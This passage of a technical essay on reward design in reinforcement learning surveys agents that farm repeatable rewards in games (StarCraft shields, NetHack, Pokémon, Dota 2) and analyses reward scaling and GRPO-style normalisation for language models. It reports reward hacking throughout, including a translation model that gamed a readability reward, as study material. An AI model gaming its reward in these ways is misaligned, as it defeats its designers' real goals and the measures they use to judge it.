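Three other algorithms in the same comparison won between 98 and 100 percent of these games, presumably with the same default reward. It isn't clear why they didn't farm points. MA-Trace trained for up to three days, usually about 300 million steps, and a shorter run might have ended before the return rose sharply.

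The same algorithm, MA-Trace, played well in a battle of six Zealots against 24 weaker Zerglings. It split its force, using the smaller group as a decoy while the larger group hid in a corner and then attacked the enemy from behind. The designers of the challenge had suggested blocking a narrow passage, but MA-Trace won 91 percent of these games with its own plan.

Dharna and colleagues write that the shield exploit was patched. If so, the patch didn't reach every experiment, since the exploit still earned agents reward in 2021, when Zawalski and colleagues ran theirs. SMAClite still rewarded damage to shields in 2023.

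Removing the bonuses would remove the incentive to farm shields, but the challenge's developers ran into another problem when they tried training without the bonuses. The agents learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. The agents were exploiting a bug rather than farming points, and Samvelyan and colleagues fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary.

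### Camping in a dungeon and watching the flowers

To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and return to the surface. Winning is too rare to serve as the only reward, so researchers usually train agents on the game score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues report that in the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monster after monster.

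A larger reward for winning would not have stopped these agents from farming points. If an agent ascends once in a million games, a prize of a million points adds only one point to its expected return, even before discounting. An agent that has never ascended has never received the prize, so the prize has no effect on its training.

Going deeper earned points too, but presumably at a greater risk of being killed, so camping may have been a sensible way for a weak player to score. Dharna and colleagues cite this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Up to a point, players who kill more monsters also get further in the game, but agents trained on the score raised it without getting further.

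In the role-playing game *Pokémon Red*, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins its first badge. A developer named Whidden therefore rewarded the agent for seeing new things (Whidden 2024, quoted in Dharna et al.). The program stored reduced screenshots and compared each new screen with them. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new screen, so each view was meant to earn a reward only once.

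At first this worked, and the agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors. Then it stopped at a spot in the first town where water rippled, flowers swayed and characters walked about. The moving parts kept combining into screens that differed enough from the stored ones to count as new. Standing there earned novelty rewards more easily than walking to the next town, and the walk earned nothing beyond the rewards for new screens along the way.

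Whidden had written a one-time bonus, but the animations made it repeatable because the program counted each new arrangement of petals as a new place. Whether an event can repeat depends on how the program detects it. Whidden easily fixed the problem by raising the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new. The animations stopped earning rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

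Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, because an agent that seeks surprise can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing unpredictably. As another fix, Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent a description of the scene, such as "flowers present", instead of raw pixels, so that it would no longer detect the swaying. They warn that the agent might then find endless novelty in the descriptions instead.

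### How much a striking case can prove

In these cases, agents trained with different learning methods farmed points in unrelated games, so farming can't be a quirk of one program. The repeatable event also varied, and could involve a target, a shield, a monster or a touch of the ball.

The 26 accounts collected by Dharna and colleagues don't show how often agents farm points. The accounts draw on the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour that turned up while people were researching something else, and they invite readers to send in more. That is a reasonable way to collect examples, but people are unlikely to report an agent that had a kill bonus and learned to win. They hope their collection demonstrates that unexpected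 behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. It may well be, but a collection chosen for surprise can't establish that without a count of the training runs in which nothing odd occurred.

Accounts of these cases also change as people retell them. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes the boat as an agent that short-circuited a racetrack by repeatedly crashing into obstacles. OpenAI's original report says the points came from the reappearing targets, and the crashes were a side effect. Someone who knew only the later version might add a penalty for collisions, but the boat could learn to avoid crashing and still circle to hit the targets.

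Zawalski and colleagues come closer to counting how often agents farm, because they report all fourteen battles they tried, including those that went well. Six of the battles have Protoss enemies, whose shields grow back. MA-Trace ended up farming in one of these six and had a median win rate of at least 85 percent in the other five. These results cover one algorithm on one set of battles, and they may undercount farming even there, because a team that drains the shields a few extra times and then wins is listed as a winner.

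## Why can a large bonus be harmless and a small one ruinous?

Zhai and colleagues trained agents on a small version of the arcade game Pacman, in which the player tries to eat all the food pellets in a maze while one ghost chases it, always by the shortest path. An agent earned 10 points for eating the last pellet, which wins the game, and lost 10 points if the ghost caught it. They compared four versions of the reward, which differed only in what the agent earned for each pellet and for each step it survived. Each win rate in the table is the average of ten training runs, each followed by 100 test games.

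| Points per pellet | Points per step survived | Wins after 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

A bonus of 10 made a single pellet worth as much as winning, but the agent still won almost every game. The final win rates of 98.4 and 97.9 percent differ by five games in a thousand, which could easily be chance, and the agent with the larger bonus learned faster. A reward of 1 point per step, a tenth of the reward for winning, reduced the win rate to 12.9 percent. Zhai and colleagues report that this agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and that the ghost eventually caught it.

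The pellets work like one-time checkpoints on the way to the goal. The agent can't collect them all without winning, so a larger pellet bonus gives it no reason to delay winning. The survival reward does give it a reason to delay, because that reward stops when the agent wins.

Even so, dodging the ghost may not have been the best policy for this reward. With one pellet left, the agent can win and collect a little over 10 points. If it can avoid the ghost forever, it can instead collect 1/(1 − γ) points by surviving, which is more only if γ is above roughly 0.9. At a lower γ, winning is still better, so the survival reward must have lowered the win rate by making winning harder to learn. Longer training might have helped, because the win rate was still rising when training stopped, and the win rate of the agent without any bonuses had jumped from 0.6 to 89.5 percent in 500 episodes.

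Small repeatable rewards have trapped agents in other games too. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that Toromanoff and colleagues noticed this in 2019 in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, where agents moved in loops that earned the same small reward repeatedly.

### How OpenAI Five learned to win for 5 points

In Dota 2, each player on a team of five controls a powerful unit called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. OpenAI Five, a system trained by playing against current and older copies of itself, beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists the system's rewards, which include 5 points for winning and 6 for destroying a single barracks. The table shows the total points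 for one side's towers and barracks, using the counts in Dota 2 Wiki's *Effigy buildings*.

| Building | Points each | Number per side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-tier tower | 2.25 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Second-tier tower | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Third-tier tower | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Fourth-tier tower | 2.25 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Barracks | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| All | | 17 | 69.75 |

The buildings were worth almost 14 times as much as the win. The true ratio was a little higher because each side also had shrines, healing buildings worth 2.25 points each. The Dota 2 Wiki's version history suggests that each side had five or two, depending on the version. Despite this imbalance in rewards, OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

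Destroyed buildings never return, so the agent can't farm them. Its team also has to destroy at least five towers, worth 14.25 points in total, before it can win. The game protects each tower until the attackers have destroyed the one before it on the same road, and it protects the Ancient until both fourth-tier towers have fallen. Damaging the Ancient earns up to 5 more points.

The other 55.5 points are optional, so a team that is about to win could raise its return by destroying the remaining buildings first. This would be a detour rather than farming, because the buildings run out. Part of the detour is useful, since destroying barracks strengthens the minor units, called creeps, that fight on the attackers' side. OpenAI Five won its two games against the champions in 38 and 21 minutes, while a typical game lasts about 45, so it can't have spent very long on detours in those games.

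The rewards for gold and experience, 0.006 and 0.002 points per unit, can be earned repeatedly. A hero that collected 600 gold a minute would earn more points in a minute and a half than it would for winning.

Berner and colleagues made the rewards *zero-sum*, so one team's gain is the other's loss. The training program subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, neither gets any net reward from it, however long the game lasts. A team that collects gold faster than its opponents still gains by prolonging the game, so the subtraction weakens the incentive to farm gold but doesn't remove it.

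The program also multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. A barracks worth 6 points at the start is worth 1.3 after 30 minutes and 0.6 after 45, while a win is still worth 5. Berner and colleagues introduced this because heroes become much stronger during a game and earn more reward towards the end, which would otherwise lead the agent to neglect the early stages. The shrinking also limits farming. A bonus collected at a steady rate forever would add up to only about 20 minutes' worth at its starting value. The actual limit is looser because income in Dota 2 rises during the game.

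One entry in the list takes away 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero. A kill also brings gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, and Berner and colleagues added the penalty because they considered the combined reward too high. If a kill brought 300 gold and 400 experience, for example, the killer would earn 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 2 points. The victim also loses a point for dying, so the zero-sum step gives each of its five opponents another 0.2 points.

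The final blow on a creep has a similar penalty of 0.16, and they estimate the total reward at about 0.4, so the gold and experience must be worth about 0.56. To know how much an agent earns for an event, a designer has to add up every reward the event triggers. This matters especially for kills, because dead heroes come back and the agent can kill them again.

Health works differently, because a hero's reward falls when it loses health and rises when it recovers, with full health worth 2 points more than none. After the zero-sum step, a team earns points for wounding an enemy and loses nearly all of them when the enemy heals. OpenAI Five therefore had little to gain from the trick the StarCraft agents used on regenerating shields.

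The balance between the rewards also changed during training, although the list of rewards stayed much the same. Every hero on the team received the 5 points for winning, but at first only the hero that earned gold was rewarded for it. Berner and colleagues gradually made the heroes share their rewards, until each received the team's average. Earning gold then added only a fifth as much to a hero's own reward as it did without sharing, while a win still added 5 points.

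They also made the agent more far-sighted over the course of training. Early on, their discount factor reduced a reward one minute away to about 37 percent of its value, so a win ten minutes away was worth about 0.0002 points. By the end, a reward had to be 14 minutes away to be reduced that much, and the same win was worth about 2.4 points. So at first the agent must have been pursuing almost nothing but bonuses. It became good at winning anyway, probably because most of the things that earned it bonuses also help a team win.

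Berner and colleagues chose the list of rewards once, using their knowledge of the game, and changed it only slightly afterwards. Their success shows that large bonuses can work, but not which of these features the agent needed.

They ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent based only on the result of the game. The agent still learned to consistently beat an opponent with hand-written rules. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written opponent about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. A lead of ten points on this scale means winning about 85 percent of games. The agent learned much more slowly than one with bonuses and played the opening less well, but it coordinated its fights near the end.

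In μRTS, agents trained only on the final result barely learned to play. Self-play may explain why the Dota 2 agent did better. When an agent plays against a copy of itself, one of the two wins every finished game, however badly they play, so rewards for winning are common even though they come only at the end. The Dota 2 agent without bonuses also differed from the agent trained with them in its horizon, which was an hour instead of three minutes. It was still far from professional level, and Berner and colleagues consider the bonuses important to the main system's success.

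### Limits on what bonuses can add up to

The rules of Dota 2 let a team destroy each building only once. Where the game doesn't set such a limit, the training program has to keep count.

Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, trained agents to follow instructions in a grid of rooms, such as putting a purple ball next to a blue key. An agent earned its main reward only for carrying out the whole instruction. It earned bonuses for completing simpler tasks on the way, such as going to the purple ball, and a trained classifier detected when it had done so. To keep agents from repeating a simple task for points, like the bicycle that rode in circles, they gave the bonus for each one only once per episode.

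An agent could still collect many different bonuses and never finish the instruction. To prevent this from paying off, they also limit the size of each bonus, λ:

λ < γ^H · r_H / N

H is the maximum number of steps in an episode, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last step, and N is the number of simple tasks. An agent that collects every bonus and then fails earns at most Nλ. The formula keeps that total below the discounted reward for succeeding on the last step.

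In one of their tasks, H is 128, N is 36, and success earns between almost 20 points at the start and 2 on the last step. If γ is 0.99, each bonus has to stay below about 0.015 points, which may be too little to guide an agent. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that a designer who knows more about the task can allow larger bonuses, which can speed up learning. For example, if a good agent needs at most 20 steps and the room has only five things worth visiting, the limit rises to about 2.8 points, more than 180 times as much.

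When an agent succeeds, the program subtracts its bonuses from the final reward, so the agent gains nothing by collecting extra ones on the way. The program keeps the bonuses after a failure, because otherwise every failed attempt would return zero and the agent would learn less from it. Agents trained this way learned clearly faster in four of six tasks. The method helped little in a task with more than 1.5 million possible instructions, and not at all in one where the simple tasks were about as hard as the full instruction.

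One-time penalties need more care than one-time bonuses. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the goal is worth 10 points and the only way to it crosses a square with a penalty. The best policy crosses the square if the penalty is 1 point, but never goes to the goal if the penalty is 10 points, because the discounted reward for reaching the goal is then smaller than the penalty. A one-time bonus of 10 points on the same square would not have kept the agent from the goal.

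A simpler limit is a budget that makes all the bonuses together worth less than winning. *Growing Action Spaces* (Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) used one for StarCraft battles with 50 to 100 units on each side. Agents earned up to 1 point for damage, as a share of the enemy army's total health, up to 4 for kills, as a share of its units, and another 8 for winning. A team that killed every enemy earned 13 points, while a team that left one alive earned less than 5. A battle that ran out of time counted as a defeat, so a team couldn't win by waiting.

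This budget assumes that an enemy can lose each point of health only once. If enemies recover, as the shielded units in StarCraft II did, and the program ignores the recovery, the team earns another point of reward each time it wears the whole army down. Ignoring discounting, eight such rounds earn as much as the bonus for winning, and the team can keep going after that. Damage is the smallest of the three rewards, and making it ten times smaller would only raise the number of rounds to 80.

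A program can avoid this by subtracting points when the enemy recovers. Farquhar and colleagues calculate damage from the change in the enemy's total health since the previous step. If a rise in health counts as negative damage, each recovery cancels the points earned for the damage it undoes, and the total reward for damage never exceeds 1.

A budget can also fail when outcomes depend on chance, even if no bonus is repeatable. It guarantees that a win earns more than a defeat, but a policy that wins more often can still have a lower return. Suppose a cautious plan earns nearly 5 points per battle by killing almost the whole enemy army, but never wins. A bold plan wins 30 percent of its battles and earns nothing in the rest, so it averages 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 points. The bold plan would have to win more than about 38 percent of its battles to earn more than the cautious one.

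Discounting can have the same effect, because bonuses usually come earlier than the win. At γ = 0.99, an 8-point win on the hundredth step is worth about 3 points at the start, less than the 5 points the agent could collect from bonuses if they came right away. This is why the formula from Mirchandani and colleagues includes γ^H.

Keeping bonuses within a budget isn't necessary either. An agent that got 10 points for each pellet and a Dota 2 agent that got 70 points for buildings both learned to win, although their bonuses broke the budget rule.

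### When the weights are wrong

Farquhar and colleagues wanted the agent to win and rewarded damage and kills only to help it learn. In many tasks, the designer cares about several things for their own sake and may give them the wrong weights. Pan and colleagues studied such errors in four simulations: cars on a highway, the response to an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a diabetic patient. They defined a true reward for each task, trained agents on a total of nine flawed versions, and measured the true reward separately. Four of the nine had the right terms but the wrong weights.

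| Task | What the training reward weighted too lightly | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Harm to health | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No |

The other five rewards left something out, measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road. The true reward fell with four of them. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but the difference has a plausible explanation. If every term the designer cares about has some positive weight, the best policy for the training reward can't be worse than another policy on every term at once. If a term is missing, the agent can give up any amount of it for a tiny gain on another term.

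This is little reassurance when the bonus is for kills. A policy that keeps killing forever and never wins also passes that test, because no other policy gets as many kills. The designer may care about kills only as a means to win, while the agents in these simulations were rewarded for things that mattered in themselves.

Wrong weights also did more damage than the table suggests. In Riverraid, the true reward favoured surviving and flying smoothly, but the training reward penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the true reward fell while the training reward kept rising. In a separate test of ways to detect bad policies, one of the researchers labelled policies by comparing their true rewards. For two wrongly weighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies counted as problematic, although the table lists only one such reward as harmful.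 Because the labels are relative, they don't contradict the table, but they make its "No" for traffic less reassuring.

Pan and colleagues mainly studied what happens as agents become more capable. They made the networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the task, and agents with larger networks often earned more training reward but less true reward. In the traffic task, they also let the controlled cars choose their acceleration more precisely, and the true reward fell while the training reward stayed about the same.

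The decline could be sudden. In one traffic task, the true reward depended on how long people's journeys took, but the training reward used the cars' average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a side road into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it merged, so the many cars on the main road didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car made no progress. A designer who tested only small networks would not have seen this problem. The error here was a wrong measure rather than a wrong weight, but the decline in the lane-changing task was also abrupt.

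These experiments date from 2022 and used small networks by today's standards. They varied the agent while keeping the weights in each training reward fixed, so they can't show how far a weight can be off before the true reward starts to fall.

A designer can't rely on checking that the training reward and the true reward rise and fall together. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each policy and found it was positive in most of their tasks, including some in which more capable agents did worse. It was also weaker for trained agents than for agents at the start of training, so a designer who checks it early will tend to overestimate how well the two rewards agree later.

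## Why not make the win worth far more, and what does reward normalisation change?

At γ = 0.99, an agent at the enemy camp should march and win if a win is worth more than 15.6 kills. A designer who doesn't want to work out such thresholds could make the win worth a million kills. Marching would then be the best policy even if the headquarters were a thousand steps away.

A larger reward for the goal sometimes helps. In the grid with keys and doors, it kept the agents from making detours, but those agents always reached the goal anyway. Raising the reward is much less useful when the agent rarely wins.

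Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained agents to play the full version of the strategy game μRTS. They gave 10 points for a win, 4 for each combat unit produced and 1 for each valid attack, so producing three combat units earned more than winning. They knew that an agent could earn more from other rewarded behaviour than from winning, but they avoided very large rewards for winning because "anecdotally large reward numbers could cause worse performance". They didn't test this, and they chose the weights by hand with very little tuning. Their best agent still beat every competition bot they tried on its training map.

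### What a rare, huge reward does to learning

Suppose an untrained agent wins one game in a thousand and gets about five kills in each of the others. If a win is worth a million points and a kill is worth one, wins add 1,000 points to the average return and kills add only five. But in about 999 of every thousand games, the agent is rewarded only for kills, so it learns to get kills before it learns to win, even though winning is the best policy. If it learns to get kills by waiting at the camp, it will win even less often.

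A larger prize doesn't make the evidence about winning more reliable, because multiplying the prize by a thousand multiplies both the average contribution of wins and its random variation by a thousand. To estimate a policy's win rate to within about 10 percent, an algorithm still needs roughly 100 wins, which means 100,000 games here.

The first win can also damage what the agent has already learned. Many algorithms use a neural network to estimate the return from each state. If the network estimates five points, a million-point win produces an error of almost a million. The algorithm corrects the network in proportion to the error. Since the same parameters produce the estimates for every state, one huge correction can spoil good estimates for other states. The algorithm then calculates advantages from the spoiled estimates.

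Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the corrections to a network's weights can grow faster than the reward. If the returns the network has to predict double, the corrections to its lower layers quadruple, because the errors and the top layer's weights both double.

They also trained a small network to convert binary numbers into decimal ones. Most of the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a low learning rate, which kept the large number from disrupting the network. But at that rate, the network hardly improved on the small numbers between the large ones. A designer whose agent wins a huge prize once in a thousand games has the same choice between unstable learning and slow learning.

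Very small rewards cause problems too. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that a standard agent's performance on a small test problem fell quickly when all rewards were much larger or much smaller than 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that rescaling rewards could have a large effect, but the effect was inconsistent across environments. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so these effects must come from the learning process. Both results are several years old, and many training programs now rescale rewards automatically.

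### Larger penalties in a simulated computer network

In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) changed the size of penalties in a simulated company network. A defending agent loses 0.1 or 1 point when an attacker takes control of a machine, depending on the machine's importance, and 10 points when the attacker disrupts the main server. They trained 15 agents with each of four sets of penalties, then scored all of them with the original penalties, where a score closer to zero is better.

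| Penalties during training | Score against Bline | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 and 10 (original) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| 1, 10 and 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

The choice of penalties made no significant difference to the final scores against Bline, an attacker that knows the network and takes an almost direct route to the main server. Two of the changes made the defence much worse against Meander, an attacker that searches each part of the network thoroughly before moving on.

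One of these changes multiplied the two larger penalties by ten and left the smallest unchanged. Like making a win worth far more, this makes the most important events count for more. The paper doesn't explain why it failed, but the penalty for repairs may have contributed. The agent normally loses 1 point for restoring a machine. If that penalty also rose to 10, restoring a minor machine would lose the agent as many points as a hundred of the smallest penalties, so it would have little reason to do it.

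The other harmful change divided every penalty by ten. The best policy stayed the same, but the agents learned slowly and ended with a score of −43.7. Bates and colleagues suspect that such small and infrequent penalties gave too weak a signal.

Multiplying every penalty by ten did no harm, and against Bline it made learning faster at first, so a moderately larger scale isn't always a problem. The study capped the largest penalty at 100 to avoid very large errors, so it can't show what happens with much larger numbers.

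The same three researchers later tested simpler rewards in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), training agents to defend simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines. On average, agents did best with a reward of +1 for each step on which no machine was compromised and −1 for each step on which all of them were. They did less well under a detailed scheme that penalised each compromised machine and costly actions, and worst when given only the −1.

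An agent can earn the +1 often, even early in training. Because the +1 measures what the defender wants, collecting it repeatedly is the intended behaviour rather than farming. If the task allows it, a designer may get further with a goal reward that the agent earns often than with a huge one that it rarely earns.

### One scale, a fixed limit, or a separate scale for each reward

Many training programs rescale rewards to avoid these numerical problems, and the methods differ in how they affect the ratio between the rewards for a kill and a win. The table applies them to Rush, the policy that kills two enemies and wins, and Hunt, which kills eight and never wins.

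| What the program does | A kill counts for | A win counts for | Rush | Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the rewards alone | 1 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Divides every reward by 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Limits each reward to at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Rescales kills and wins separately | 0.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

For the last row, suppose the agent plays Rush in half its games and Hunt in the other half. The program divides each kind of reward by its *standard deviation*, which is 3 for the kill rewards and 5 for the win rewards. Standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. A win is then worth six kills instead of ten, a ratio no one chose, and the two policies tie.

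Raising the reward for a win to a million points would not change the last two rows. With a fixed limit, the win would still count for 1. With separate scales, the standard deviation would grow by the same factor as the reward, so dividing by it would cancel the increase.

Dividing all rewards by the same number preserves the ratio between them. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) proposes a way to choose this number and increases the scale when rewards are sparse. But one common scale can't make a rare, huge reward easy to learn from. If one game in a thousand brings a million-point win, the standard deviation of the returns is about 31,600, so each kill counts for only 0.00003 after rescaling. The corrections are no longer enormous, but the agent learns almost nothing from kills, so the reward is effectively sparse again.

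#### Clipping on Atari games

*Clipping* limits each reward to a fixed range. The deep Q-network (DQN), a program from 2015, clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 so that it could learn many Atari games with the same settings. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, while a pellet is worth 25, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. After clipping, both are worth 1, so an agent has no reason to prefer a ghost.

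An agent with clipped rewards learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this a good heuristic for Atari but warn that it doesn't generalise to other domains. In the battle game, clipping would encourage farming, because an easy kill would count for as much as a win.

Pop-Art is a method designed to replace reward clipping. It tracks the running average and scale of the returns the network has to predict, and trains the network on rescaled versions of them. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to the original units, stay the same. This keeps a new record score from disturbing the estimates for other states. With one typical setting, rescaled returns always stay between −100 and 100, however large the reward.

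Pop-Art changes how the network learns, but not which rewards are worth more. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the agent trained with clipped rewards. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 Atari games. The median improvement was 0.4 percent, but the mean was 34 percent because scores rose sharply in some games.

In other games, restoring the true rewards lowered the score. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues think this was partly because both agents had a discount factor of 0.99, which gave little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. Later agents play Atari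 far better than these 2016 agents, but clipping still removes the difference between large and small rewards.

### How group-relative training works

Rescaling has become especially important in the training of language models. A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate returns:

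1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. In the original work there were 64.
2. A program or another model gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which applies to every token, or piece of text, in the answer.

When there are several rewards, they are usually added up before the third step. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and only the first is correct, earning 1 point. The attempts also earn bonuses of 0, 5, 10 and 5, perhaps for showing their working. The table shows the advantages under GRPO and two newer methods, GDPO and CorrGRPO.

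| Attempt | Correctness | Bonus | Total | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.33 | +0.32 | −7.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.08 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | +1.49 | +0.84 | +7.84 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.08 | −0.58 | −0.41 |

The average total is 5.25 and the standard deviation is about 3.19. The correct answer is 4.25 points below average, so GRPO gives it an advantage of −4.25/3.19, or about −1.33. GRPO then makes the only correct answer less likely and the wrong answer with the largest bonus more likely.

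The bonus determines the outcome because it varies much more than correctness does. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that GRPO's advantages correlate more strongly with rewards that vary more. For example, if two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98.

They saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. A small Llama model trained with GRPO avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its English answers scored 0.99 for readability. A separate model judged the translations and preferred the trained model's to the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time.

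### Separate scales in GDPO

Ichihara and colleagues dealt with this by normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. They prove that if the rewards are unrelated to one another, each has the same correlation with the advantage, whatever its original scale. The Llama model trained with this method beat the original in 68.8 percent of comparisons.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward in the same way and then rescale the sums across the whole training batch. This was meant to preserve information that GRPO loses. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task with two rewards of 1 point each, and one attempt earns nothing. GRPO gives the other attempt an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

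In the group of four, the standard deviation is 0.433 for correctness and 3.54 for the bonus. After normalisation, the correct attempt gets +1.73 for correctness and −1.41 for its missing bonus, a total of +0.32. The wrong attempt with the largest bonus gets −0.58 and +1.41, a total of about +0.84. The table omits GDPO's final rescaling, which multiplies all four advantages by the same positive number. GDPO therefore makes the correct answer more likely, but increases the likelihood of that wrong answer more.

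A designer using GRPO could put the correct attempt first by giving more than 10 points for correctness. With GDPO, raising the points would have no effect, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its normalised values, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes. The designer has to apply a weight after normalising instead. In this group, a weight above about 1.22 for correctness would be enough, but another group would need a different one.

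GDPO can even do worse than GRPO. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on each question, so a reward that barely varies gets a very large weight. If the bonuses in the example were 4.99, 5.00, 5.01 and 5.00, GDPO would give almost exactly the same advantages as before, and a wrong answer would get the highest advantage because of a 0.02-point difference. GRPO would give the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and all the others a negative one.

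GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the experiments by Liu and colleagues. In one, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, rewarding it for correct calls and for the right format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and the format was correct 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO.

They also trained models to solve mathematical problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within the limit. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 percent after GDPO and 23.1 percent after GRPO. It had scored 29.8 percent before training, so GDPO kept almost all of the model's accuracy while reducing the share of answers over the limit from 91.5 to 6.5 percent.

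With either method, the model learned the easier reward, length, first. It earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. In a larger model, lowering the weight for length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. So equal scales, or even a larger weight for correctness, didn't make the model learn correctness first.

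### Correlations between rewards

Rewards often rise and fall together, which also affects normalisation. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that GRPO divides by a number that depends on how much each reward varies and how the rewards are related, so a reward with a large scale can dominate it. CorrGRPO keeps the numerator, the total reward minus the group average, but replaces the denominator with the square root of the sum of all correlations between pairs of rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself.

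In the group of four, correctness and the bonus have a correlation of about −0.82. The sum is 1 + 1 − 0.82 − 0.82, or about 0.37, and its square root is 0.61. CorrGRPO therefore gives the correct attempt an advantage of −4.25/0.61, or about −7. Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by the same positive factor, so it changes the size of the update but never the sign of an advantage or the order of the attempts.

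The method can still improve training, because the factor differs between questions and so changes how much each one contributes. Hu and colleagues trained coding models on a sum of seven rewards, including one for passing every test. With the method, their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, solved 24.1 percent of held-out problems from the programming site LeetCode, compared with 15.8 percent after GRPO and 16.2 percent after GDPO. They also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a score that combined the two aims, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 60.1 to 89.6 percent, while an 8-billion-parameter model fell slightly, from 80.3 to 79.6 percent.

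Models trained with CorrGRPO often kept producing more varied answers for longer, which Hu and colleagues think helps explain the gains. They also warn that their method doesn't correct misspecified rewards.

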